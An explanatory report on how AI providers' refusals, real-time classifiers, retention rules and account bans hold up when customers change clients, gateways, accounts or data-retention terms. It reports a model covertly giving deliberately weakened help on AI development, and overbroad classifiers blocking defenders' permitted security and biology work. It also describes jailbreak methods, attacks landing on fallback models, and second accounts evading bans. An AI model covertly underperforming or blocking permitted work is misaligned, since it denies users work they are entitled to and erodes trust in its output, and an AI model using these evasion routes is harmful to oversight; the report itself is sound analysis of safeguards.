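# Whether AI providers' refusals and account bans survive changes to client settings

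## What the user controls and what the provider controls

The strongest AI models run on servers owned by the company that made them or by a cloud company that works with it. Customers reach them over the internet through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A coding agent, for example, runs on a developer's laptop, uses the API to send the developer's instructions and code to the model, and carries out the edits and commands that come back. The provider is the company that runs the model and sets the rules for its use, and the client is the program on the customer's side.

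Providers forbid some uses, such as building malware, and enforce these rules with safeguards. The model may decline a request, a separate filter may block it, and the provider may close the account. Customers can change much of how they connect, including which program they use and how long the provider stores their data. Whether the safeguards still work after such changes became a commercial question in 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of storage the default condition for using its most capable models and OpenAI previewed a design meant to avoid that condition.

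### One request, from the laptop to the model and back

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, why a test is failing. The client, which runs on the developer's laptop, sends the model a prompt containing the question and whatever files the agent has read so far. All prompts and model outputs travel over an encrypted connection, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. If the next step is to run the test, the model replies with the command, and the client runs it on the laptop and sends the result back in another request. One question can lead to dozens of requests, and the provider learns about events on the laptop only through what the client includes in them.

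The developer can change nearly everything at this step, unless an employer manages the machine and has locked some settings. The client also keeps a plain-text transcript on the laptop's disk for 30 days by default, and deleting it does not affect the provider's copy.

A gateway is a server that may sit between the laptop and the provider, where it forwards requests and can log, filter or redirect them. Companies run gateways to keep credentials, budgets and audit logs in one place. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes a setup in which the gateway issues each developer a credential, then forwards everybody's traffic under a single credential that belongs to the company. The company's administrators decide what the gateway passes on. It must leave certain technical fields intact for the service to work, but Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* allows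 it to keep, rather than forward, the identifiers of the session and of the agent that sent the request. A developer cannot always opt out of the gateway, because Anthropic's client ignores a locally set address if the employer has fixed a different one in managed settings.

On its side, the provider first checks the credential sent with every request, usually an API key or a session token. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends, and it works for anyone who has it. A session token is a temporary pass that the provider issues after a person logs in through a browser, and the client renews it in the background. The provider links either one to an organisation, the customer account to which members, keys, bills and data settings belong.

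The type of key determines how much the check reveals about a person. Anthropic's *Authentication* guide for the API distinguishes a personal key, which acts as a named user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation, from a service account key, which identifies a piece of software. An older type, the workspace key, acts as neither a user nor a service account and keeps working after its creator leaves. Customers create and delete their own keys, but the provider's server checks them and returns an error if a key is malformed, revoked or expired, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*.

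Anthropic checks the credential rather than the laptop. Its *Authentication* page for Claude Code explains how to keep a work account and a personal account on one machine. Its *Error reference* describes how an old key from a disabled organisation can lock out a developer who has a valid subscription.

Next, a real-time classifier checks the prompt. This automated system, separate from the model that answers, scores requests and replies and can block them or send them to another model. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some of them specially trained to detect one type of violation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If the classifier blocks the request before the model has produced anything, the client receives an empty reply marked "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", as described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

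The classifiers run on the provider's side, so no setting on the laptop turns them off. Anthropic relaxes them for security professionals who apply to its *Cyber Verification Program* and are approved after a check of who they are and what they do. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the approval later.

The model itself may also decline a request, as it learned to do in training, and strictly speaking only this is a refusal. The API gives classifier blocks and model refusals the same label, but Anthropic treats them as distinct, and they fail in different ways. Only the provider can retrain the model, but the customer controls the prompt, so people who want to get around a refusal change the prompt's wording, its claimed purpose, or how much of the task it reveals.

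Classifiers also score the reply. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an older model, describes filters that monitor inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter can also stop an answer partway through, in which case the stream ends with the "refusal" marker that Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. The input check, model and output check need not run in sequence, since Anthropic can run several classifiers at once during the conversation. A company on Claude's Enterprise plan can add its own policy check, and Anthropic does not let the client retry a request that this check has denied.

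The provider normally keeps a record after sending the reply. Anthropic's standard retention period for business customers is 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, replies and the classifiers' results. The records are on the provider's servers or, for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, in that cloud company's environment.

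Stored records allow cross-request monitoring, in which a provider analyzes many requests, sessions or accounts together to find misuse that no single request shows. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Any one of them might pass for an odd question, so a system needs the whole series to recognize the attempt.

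The last step is account enforcement, in which the provider throttles, suspends or permanently closes an account or organisation for breaking its rules. The provider's automated systems and staff make this decision on the provider's machines, and a suspension takes effect at the login check when the next request arrives. The customer can contact support but has no setting that reverses the decision.

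### What a customer can change

Client settings, meaning anything the customer can choose or request about how it connects, fall into five kinds.

| Kind of setting | What the customer changes | Where the change takes effect | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether and how long the provider stores prompts and replies | The provider's or cloud company's servers | The provider's, to go below its standard period |
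| Telemetry | Whether the client reports usage and error data to its maker | The user's machine | Nobody's, unless an employer manages the machine |
| Client program | Which program sends the requests, and in what version or modified form | The user's machine | As for telemetry |
| Network route | Whether requests pass through a VPN, company proxy, gateway or cloud platform | The network between client and provider | That of whoever runs the network or platform |
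| Account | Which login, key or organisation the requests come under | The provider's login check | The provider's, which issues the account |

Retention counts as a client setting because the customer requests it, but unlike the other settings, it is not set in the client. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering, with stated exceptions. Anthropic turns ZDR on for Claude Code one organisation at a time, after confirming that the customer is eligible, and the customer's administrators cannot turn it on from their settings page. Coverage depends on the account used to log in, so a developer at a ZDR company who signs in with a personal account gets the personal account's retention terms.

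A user who turns off telemetry in Claude Code still sends every prompt to the model. The telemetry consists of operational measurements such as latency, reliability and usage patterns. It contains no code or file paths, and Claude Code sends it separately from prompts.

### Why the prompt has to arrive in readable form

A hosted model can answer only text that its server can read. Encryption protects the prompt from others on the network, but it ends on the provider's side. OpenAI says that requests sent to its American or European addresses are decrypted in the chosen region. The server then converts the text into the numbers on which the model computes. If the customer encrypted the prompt with a key that the server lacked, the model would receive meaningless input. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's services do not use them.

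The provider's control is strongest on the server. A VPN hides the customer's network address and a modified client can leave out identifiers, but the customer must still send the prompt to get an answer. A classifier running alongside the model can therefore check the same text the model receives, however it was sent. The provider can also refuse to serve a model at all. Anthropic uses the term Covered Model for a model capable enough that Anthropic requires 30-day data retention by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the policies to these models on every platform that offers them, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) has no permission to use such a model, the server rejects its requests however the client is configured.

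People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware face only the model's refusals, and with some skill they can train those away.

A provider can let its machines read data without letting its employees read it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption and specially secured computing can support strong guardrails without routine human access. Anthropic lets approved reviewers open the records it retains for Covered Models only through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system has flagged the content, and it logs each access.

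A provider can read a prompt and still be misled by it, because the prompt may show only one harmless-looking piece of a harmful project. The provider would also like to know who sent the prompt and what that person asked last week, but a prompt doesn't necessarily include either. Identifying the person depends on credentials and seeing their earlier requests depends on storage, and customers' choices affect both.

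### Three questions to ask of each change

A change of setting can weaken a safeguard without switching it off, so it is not enough to ask whether the safeguard is still on. For any control and any change, there are three things to establish:

1. Does the control still run?
2. Does it still receive the same information?
3. Can it still act on the person responsible?

If one of 200 developers behind a company's gateway asks for malware, the classifier still receives the same prompt and blocks it. The request arrives under the company's credential, so the provider can warn or suspend the company, or ask it who was responsible, but cannot single out the developer. The developer's name is in the gateway's log, which belongs to the company. The classifier therefore passes the first two parts of the test, while account enforcement still runs but fails the third.

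That failure need not do serious harm. An honest company can find the developer faster than the provider could, and it has a strong reason to because it could lose its own access. The arrangement leaves part of the policing to the customer, so how well it works depends on the customer.

### Ordinary reasons and attempts to escape

All five settings have legitimate uses, the clearest of which is complying with confidentiality law. American hospitals and their suppliers handle patient records under the health-privacy law HIPAA, and Anthropic offers arrangements for using Claude Code under it, including zero data retention (ZDR). Another arrangement, Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, does not cover sessions that run through a gateway or an outside cloud platform, so complying with a privacy rule can lead a customer to choose a more direct connection as well as less storage. OpenAI says in *Offering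 Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. It lists financial records, business plans and unpublished research among the material at stake.

Company networks explain many of the other changes to client settings. Many firms send all outgoing traffic through a proxy, and a gateway lets them cap spending and revoke one employee's access without affecting anyone else's. Individuals turn off telemetry because they don't want their usage measured, and keep two accounts to separate work from a hobby.

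People trying to escape enforcement use some of the same settings as ordinary users. An employee on hotel wifi may use a VPN, and so may someone whose last account the provider closed. The setting alone is weak evidence, and the user's conduct is better evidence. For example, OpenAI describes bad actors who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's safeguards team also works to block fraudulent account creation.

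The providers' own rules fit this reading. Claude Code works with most VPNs, and its users may turn off telemetry without approval. Users need approval for changes that would greatly reduce the provider's protection, such as zero data retention or weaker cyber classifiers, and the provider then wants to know who is asking. The weak point in this scheme is the account, because a person who uses a second account or someone else's key starts with a clean record.

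## Refusals and real-time classifiers

Trained refusals and real-time classifiers work from a new account's first request, when the provider has no record to check. Changing the client program, the network route or the retention terms does not switch off either safeguard. However, both depend on the content of the prompt, which the customer writes.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a useful case because Anthropic also offers the model under another name with some safeguards lifted.

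### Refusals learned in training

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. The provider then trains it further on conversations and rewards the kinds of reply it wants. If someone in those conversations asks how to make a nerve agent, the provider rewards a refusal. After many such examples, the model tends to refuse similar requests, including ones that weren't in its training.

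This tendency is spread through the model's weights, the same numbers that let it write code or translate. A trained refusal can be fairly precise, because the model can answer only the safe part of a question or consider the user's stated purpose.

That sensitivity to context also makes refusals easier to evade, because a user can reword the request or invent a purpose. A prompt that gets past safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a wide range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. Providers therefore add other safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of usage as individually imperfect but hard to beat in combination.

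### How Anthropic builds and tests a classifier

A classifier only has to produce a score, so its makers don't have to train it to be helpful as well. An attacker needs wording that both gets the main model to help and gets past the classifier, which is harder than doing either alone.

Anthropic's current method originated in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues. They began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid, mostly about chemical weapons. A language model turned the list into thousands of example requests and replies, some disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. The second scores a reply while the model is writing it, so it can stop the reply partway.

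Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a Claude model. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without real-time classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

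The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), fixes a flaw in the first design. A classifier that checks only the reply can miss harmful content when the prompt has arranged for the reply to look innocent, for example by agreeing on code words. The new version checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This takes a lot of compute, so a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one. The researchers also trained probes, which are very small classifiers that take the model's internal computations as input. The resulting system used a fortieth of the compute of their baseline conversation classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

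Those low rates came from classifiers with a narrow target, but Fable 5 needed much broader ones. Anthropic's launch post lists their targets as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). Many harmless questions touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

How many requests a classifier blocks depends on where the provider draws the line. Anthropic deliberately draws it so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". With a wide margin, fewer harmful requests get through, and an attacker gains less from a small jailbreak because it may unlock only the probably harmless requests within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

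A provider can change what its classifier blocks after launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Questions about lab results and symptoms now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

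Fable 5's safeguards did well in the launch tests for cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the model made no progress on a set of offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

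By June 12, three days after the launch, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had used a narrow jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline until July 1. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The episode is consistent with the test results, since the tests had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks and clearly harmful requests, and this was a narrow technique for borderline work.

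### What happens to a blocked request

A request that runs into these safeguards can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What causes it | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The model's training | A refusal from the model itself |
| Block | A classifier, before the model has written anything | An empty reply, usually with the category of the problem |
| Cut-off | A classifier, partway through the reply | An unfinished text, which Anthropic advises developers to discard |
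| Handover | A classifier, where a fallback model is available | An answer from a weaker model and a notice of the switch |

When Fable 5 launched, if a user of the Claude app asked it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the classifier would flag the request and keep Fable from answering. The system would then pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tell the user it had done so. Opus 4.8 could still decline because it had its own safeguards.

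Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a flat refusal. The handover also suits the purpose of the classifiers, which is to withhold what only Fable can do. But it gives attackers a second model to target. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, those attacks reached only the weaker model.

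Developers who use the API have to set up the handover themselves. According to Anthropic's API guide, they can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three from a list of permitted models. In Anthropic's automatic version, only a classifier block triggers the handover. The developer's setting therefore determines whether a weaker model can try to answer a blocked request, but no setting makes Fable answer it.

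After a handover, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, because another attempt on the original model would probably fail. One false alarm can therefore leave a developer on the weaker model for much of a coding session. To recognize the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and does not store the text itself for this purpose.

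According to Anthropic, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, but the rate varied widely between users. A novelist might never see a handover, while a biologist in June 2026 would have seen one for most work questions. The rate has probably fallen since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Fable 5.1, released on September 1, would bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

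The current version, Fable 5.2, works the same way with different fallback models. In most Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

OpenAI adopted a similar design for Codex, its coding agent. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users whose legitimate work set off the monitors could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber.

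### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. Its system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, disclosed that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

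Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a working tool without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research, according to Goldman.

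Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced its explanation, which was that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing. Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly, and a hidden safeguard could also be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It now considered hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off. Requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would see the reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

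Anthropic's argument about probing has some merit, since an attacker who sees each block can adjust the next attempt. But honest users can't appeal a block they don't know about, and may act on a bad answer believing it is the model's best. Hidden limits also make ordinary results harder to trust, because any poor answer might be deliberate.

### Text that the server cannot verify

Most of what the model and the classifier read comes from the client, which can supply:

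- the system prompt, in which an application's developer tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow
- files from the user's project, or the results of commands that an agent has run
- the earlier conversation, which the client sends again with each new request
- statements about who the user is and what the user has permission to do

The server can check very little of the conversation history that a client sends. Anthropic's API checks the blocks that hold the model's own reasoning, and it rejects some requests in which a client has moved or dropped the markers around them. It doesn't check ordinary text in this way. Developers have good reasons to shorten an old conversation or to write sample replies for the model to imitate, so the API has to accept text that the model never wrote.

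Claims of permission cause the most trouble in cybersecurity. Penetration testers are hired to break into a client's systems and find weak points before criminals do, using the same methods as criminals. A tester and a criminal may send the model identically worded requests, and both may claim to have the owner's permission. According to Anthropic's description of its cyber safeguards, the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A server cannot confirm either fact from the prompt.

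Legitimate and dangerous research can also look alike in biology. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

The classifier therefore still runs on the whole prompt, but an honest description of a project and an invented one can look alike. Better training can't fully solve this, because the facts needed to tell them apart aren't in the conversation.

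One solution is to judge the requested activity and ignore the user's stated reason for it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. A second group, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which are routine for professionals. A third, lower-risk group includes scanning public systems, though the safety margin still catches a large fraction of these requests. The fourth is plainly benign work such as debugging, which Anthropic intends to allow. Fable 5 blocks the high-risk group for everyone, and Anthropic plans to keep doing so until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy. Attackers therefore gain little by lying about their purpose, but defenders can't get access by truthfully explaining theirs.

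### Fable and Mythos

The other solution is to check the customer in advance and attach the result to the account. Fable and Mythos work this way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all customers. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

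Anthropic can lift the safeguards on one subject and keep the others. In June 2026 it gave Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted to the partners of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. According to Anthropic's launch post, it planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards in place. The model is the same in both cases, so the level of protection depends on permissions that Anthropic sets on its servers, and nothing installed on a laptop can grant them. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the analyst firm Forrester, points out that companies depend on this control, but Anthropic decides what it covers and how sensitive it is.

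Comparing Fable with Mythos also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users they aren't aimed at, which evidently depends on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

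Security professionals get lighter safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic reorganised in October 2026 into three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
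| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Companies also submit registration details, and penetration-testing firms need evidence such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic considers who the work is for and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

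The permission applies to a particular part of the customer's account. In a company that uses the API, an administrator assigns it to a workspace, a subdivision with its own members and keys. Approval does not carry over to the company's other organisations. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists a personal workspace as one place where an approved user will still encounter blocks. A developer can therefore face stricter safeguards after accidentally logging in with the wrong account.

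This arrangement makes login security more important, because a thief who steals an approved user's credentials also gets the lighter safeguards. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multi-factor authentication and, for Defense Access, API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will not allow API keys at all, and the two higher tiers already require administrators to turn them off. If a company on either of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the company is back within the limit.

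### Older models and adjustable filters

A customer can also get different safeguards by choosing a different model. Anthropic fits safeguards to each model's capabilities, so an older model may have fewer. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's launch post. In an older version of its developer guide, Anthropic suggested that customers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions.

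Such a switch gives the user a weaker safeguard but also a weaker model, so it doesn't provide the newest model's abilities without its classifiers. A provider can accept this as long as the older model adds little to what attackers can find elsewhere, and can withdraw that model when it starts to add more.

Some cloud companies add their own filters. Microsoft filters the OpenAI models it sells on its Azure platform and lets customers adjust how strictly the filter treats subjects such as violence or hate, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. Adjusting a cloud company's filter does not remove the safeguards that come with the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same kind of cybersecurity refusal for customers who use Fable 5 through its Bedrock service.

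Retention is a separate matter. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic from customers with zero data retention.

### The cost to defenders

Blocks on harmless work especially affect the people who protect computer systems. A defender investigating an attack has to ask about malware and exploits, usually in plain words, whereas an attacker can disguise the request or use another model. The defender also has more reason to obey the provider's rules, because they have an employer and a contract. On this view, a broad classifier slows down defenders more than attackers.

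Anthropic's documents support much of the complaint. Anthropic describes high-risk dual-use activities as part of security professionals' daily work but still blocks them. In a statement on access to Fable and Mythos, it acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad. Its pricing also reflects the problem. Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output, to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

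Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Forrester predicted that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a collection of prompts to get around the fallback. If that happened, honest users would learn to evade the safeguard, and their attempts would be harder to tell from an attacker's.

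Anthropic replies, in part, that the blocks hinder defenders less than it seems, because defenders still get an answer from a capable model and can do ordinary defensive work without special permission. In practice, the line between allowed and blocked work has been unclear. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards listed reverse engineering of malware (taking it apart to see how it works) among the benign activities that the classifiers should allow. By October, Anthropic was warning that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and was advising affected professionals to apply for verification.

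The verification programme is the better answer because it supplies the fact that the prompt can't. It works best for an established company with certificates and a security team. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand was delaying Red Team Access decisions in autumn 2026. It acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked from some permitted work. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not the tier that covers writing exploits, regardless of their record.

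Blocking Fable inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers if weaker models can find the same flaw, as they could in the Amazon case. The argument for a block is much stronger where Fable can find flaws that no other widely available model can. Anthropic says it aims to block searches for those flaws in particular, but a classifier has to allow or block a request before anyone knows what the search will find.

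## What zero data retention turns off and what it leaves on

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes most of the data a provider stores, which weakens safeguards that depend on that data for later checks. It doesn't affect safeguards that work immediately, such as real-time classifiers, which assess text as it arrives. How much data remains depends on the provider.

### Who can get it

None of the four large providers offers ZDR as a switch in the client. An Anthropic customer that later creates a second organisation has to ask for ZDR again. Anthropic also has separate ZDR arrangements for the API and for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan. Its *API and data retention* calls the API arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from a newer version in which the customer holds the monitoring data.

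Administrators whose organisation has Legacy ZDR can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace themselves and leave the others unchanged.

OpenAI also requires approval. The customer's administrators can then choose ZDR or a lighter option called Modified Abuse Monitoring, either for the whole organisation or for a single project. Both keep prompts and replies out of the logs that OpenAI uses to look for abuse. ZDR also overrides a client setting. If a program asks OpenAI to store a reply by setting the "store" parameter to true, the server still treats it as false. ZDR has never covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

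Microsoft's nearest equivalent, for the models it sells on Azure, is modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Approved customers can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking their Azure resource's settings for an entry named "ContentLogging" with the value "false", which appears only when storage is off.

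Google sells its own and other companies' models through a cloud service, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Whether Google may log a customer's suspicious prompts there depends more on the customer's contract than on an application for an exemption. Google may log them if the customer uses the service under its standard online terms, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

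### Settings that people mistake for it

People with a personal Claude plan can choose whether Anthropic trains new models on their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, it keeps the data for five years if they agree and still keeps it for 30 days, the standard period for business customers, if they don't. Businesses don't need ZDR to stay out of training, because Anthropic doesn't train on their prompts and code unless they choose to provide them for training.

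Anthropic deletes incognito chats on business plans within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violations, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If a user deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from their history immediately but can also stay in Anthropic's back-end storage for up to 30 days.

Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default. Anthropic's own retention period is also 30 days by default, so the two are easy to confuse, but changing the local limit doesn't affect Anthropic's copy. Users can shorten the local limit to one day. The client rejects a value of zero with an error, but a separate setting stops it from writing transcripts at all.

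Keeping local transcripts only briefly is good for security, because they are unencrypted and contain whatever passed through the agent's tools, including any password a command printed. However, a ZDR customer may have no other complete copy of a session.

### What happens to flagged text

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep a session's prompts and replies for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session for misuse. The same limit applies to customers without ZDR. Anthropic may also keep data when the law requires it.

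Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) so that it can enforce its usage policy, but it doesn't say for how long. For business customers in general, it keeps classification scores for up to seven years if a classifier has flagged the chat. It lists ZDR agreements as an exception to its usual 30-day deletion of prompts and replies, but it doesn't say whether the seven-year period for scores applies under ZDR.

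The seven-year limit may well apply to flagged ZDR sessions, but this is an inference from the fact that Anthropic announces no shorter one. If it does apply, Anthropic could have a score but no text to check it against for up to five years. Anthropic doesn't say how long it keeps the results for sessions that no classifier flagged.

OpenAI keeps less under zero data retention (ZDR), and its staff cannot read a ZDR customer's prompts and replies, even flagged ones. OpenAI checks each interaction separately and receives only a limited signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Images are an exception because American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps any suspected of containing it for manual review.

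OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. Under one form, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may store text that its classifiers flag and have people read it, but only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This resembles Anthropic's standing exception, except that OpenAI gives notice first. OpenAI can therefore collect evidence only of what the customer does after the notice, and a guilty user may stop on hearing of it.

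On Azure, Microsoft normally uses classifiers to score prompts and replies, and other software to look for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. If the system flags something, an AI model may review a sample of the text. A Microsoft employee reviews it if the result of the automated review is too uncertain or automated review isn't available.

Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft doesn't store text for employees to review. Automated review may continue while a request is being processed, and Microsoft may limit the customer's access if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, which is credible because employees were reviewing the cases that were hardest for its software. Less accurate detection can miss abuse and also lead to more accusations against innocent customers.

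Google's rules depend on the model as well as the contract. For most of its own models, Google may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees read them, unless the customer has a master agreement. It has stricter rules for "Advanced AI", a group of models from other companies that includes Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google stores every prompt sent to these models, and every reply, for up to 30 days. A customer who wants an exemption needs approval from the company that made the model.

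Google has a third set of rules for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), under which it may log prompts and replies for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. For customers with a master agreement, Google says these logs still meet zero data retention (ZDR) standards because no Google employee reviews them.

### Features and models that need storage

Some features can't work without storing text. A provider can block them for ZDR customers or let those customers use them outside the arrangement.

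For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic blocks features that are incompatible with zero data retention. The client may still display these features, but using one produces an error. Anthropic enforces the block on its servers, as it does for Covered Models, so modifying the client does not bypass it.

Anthropic tells customers with Legacy ZDR not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover. It keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. For customers with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health records, the API does reject most requests that use an uncovered feature.

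OpenAI also keeps data for some features when ZDR is on, including uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations. Even for an ordinary request, it may hold encrypted data computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to speed up later requests.

Google leaves the most work to the customer. In Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, ZDR is a list of things to switch off or avoid:

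- Google caches data from prompts for up to 24 hours by default, and for some models it may write the cache to durable storage.
- One of its programming interfaces has its own "store" parameter, which is true unless the developer sets it to false.
- Answers that draw on Google Search leave query logs for three days, and answers that draw on Google Maps leave prompts and output for 30 days. Customers can prevent this only by not using these features.

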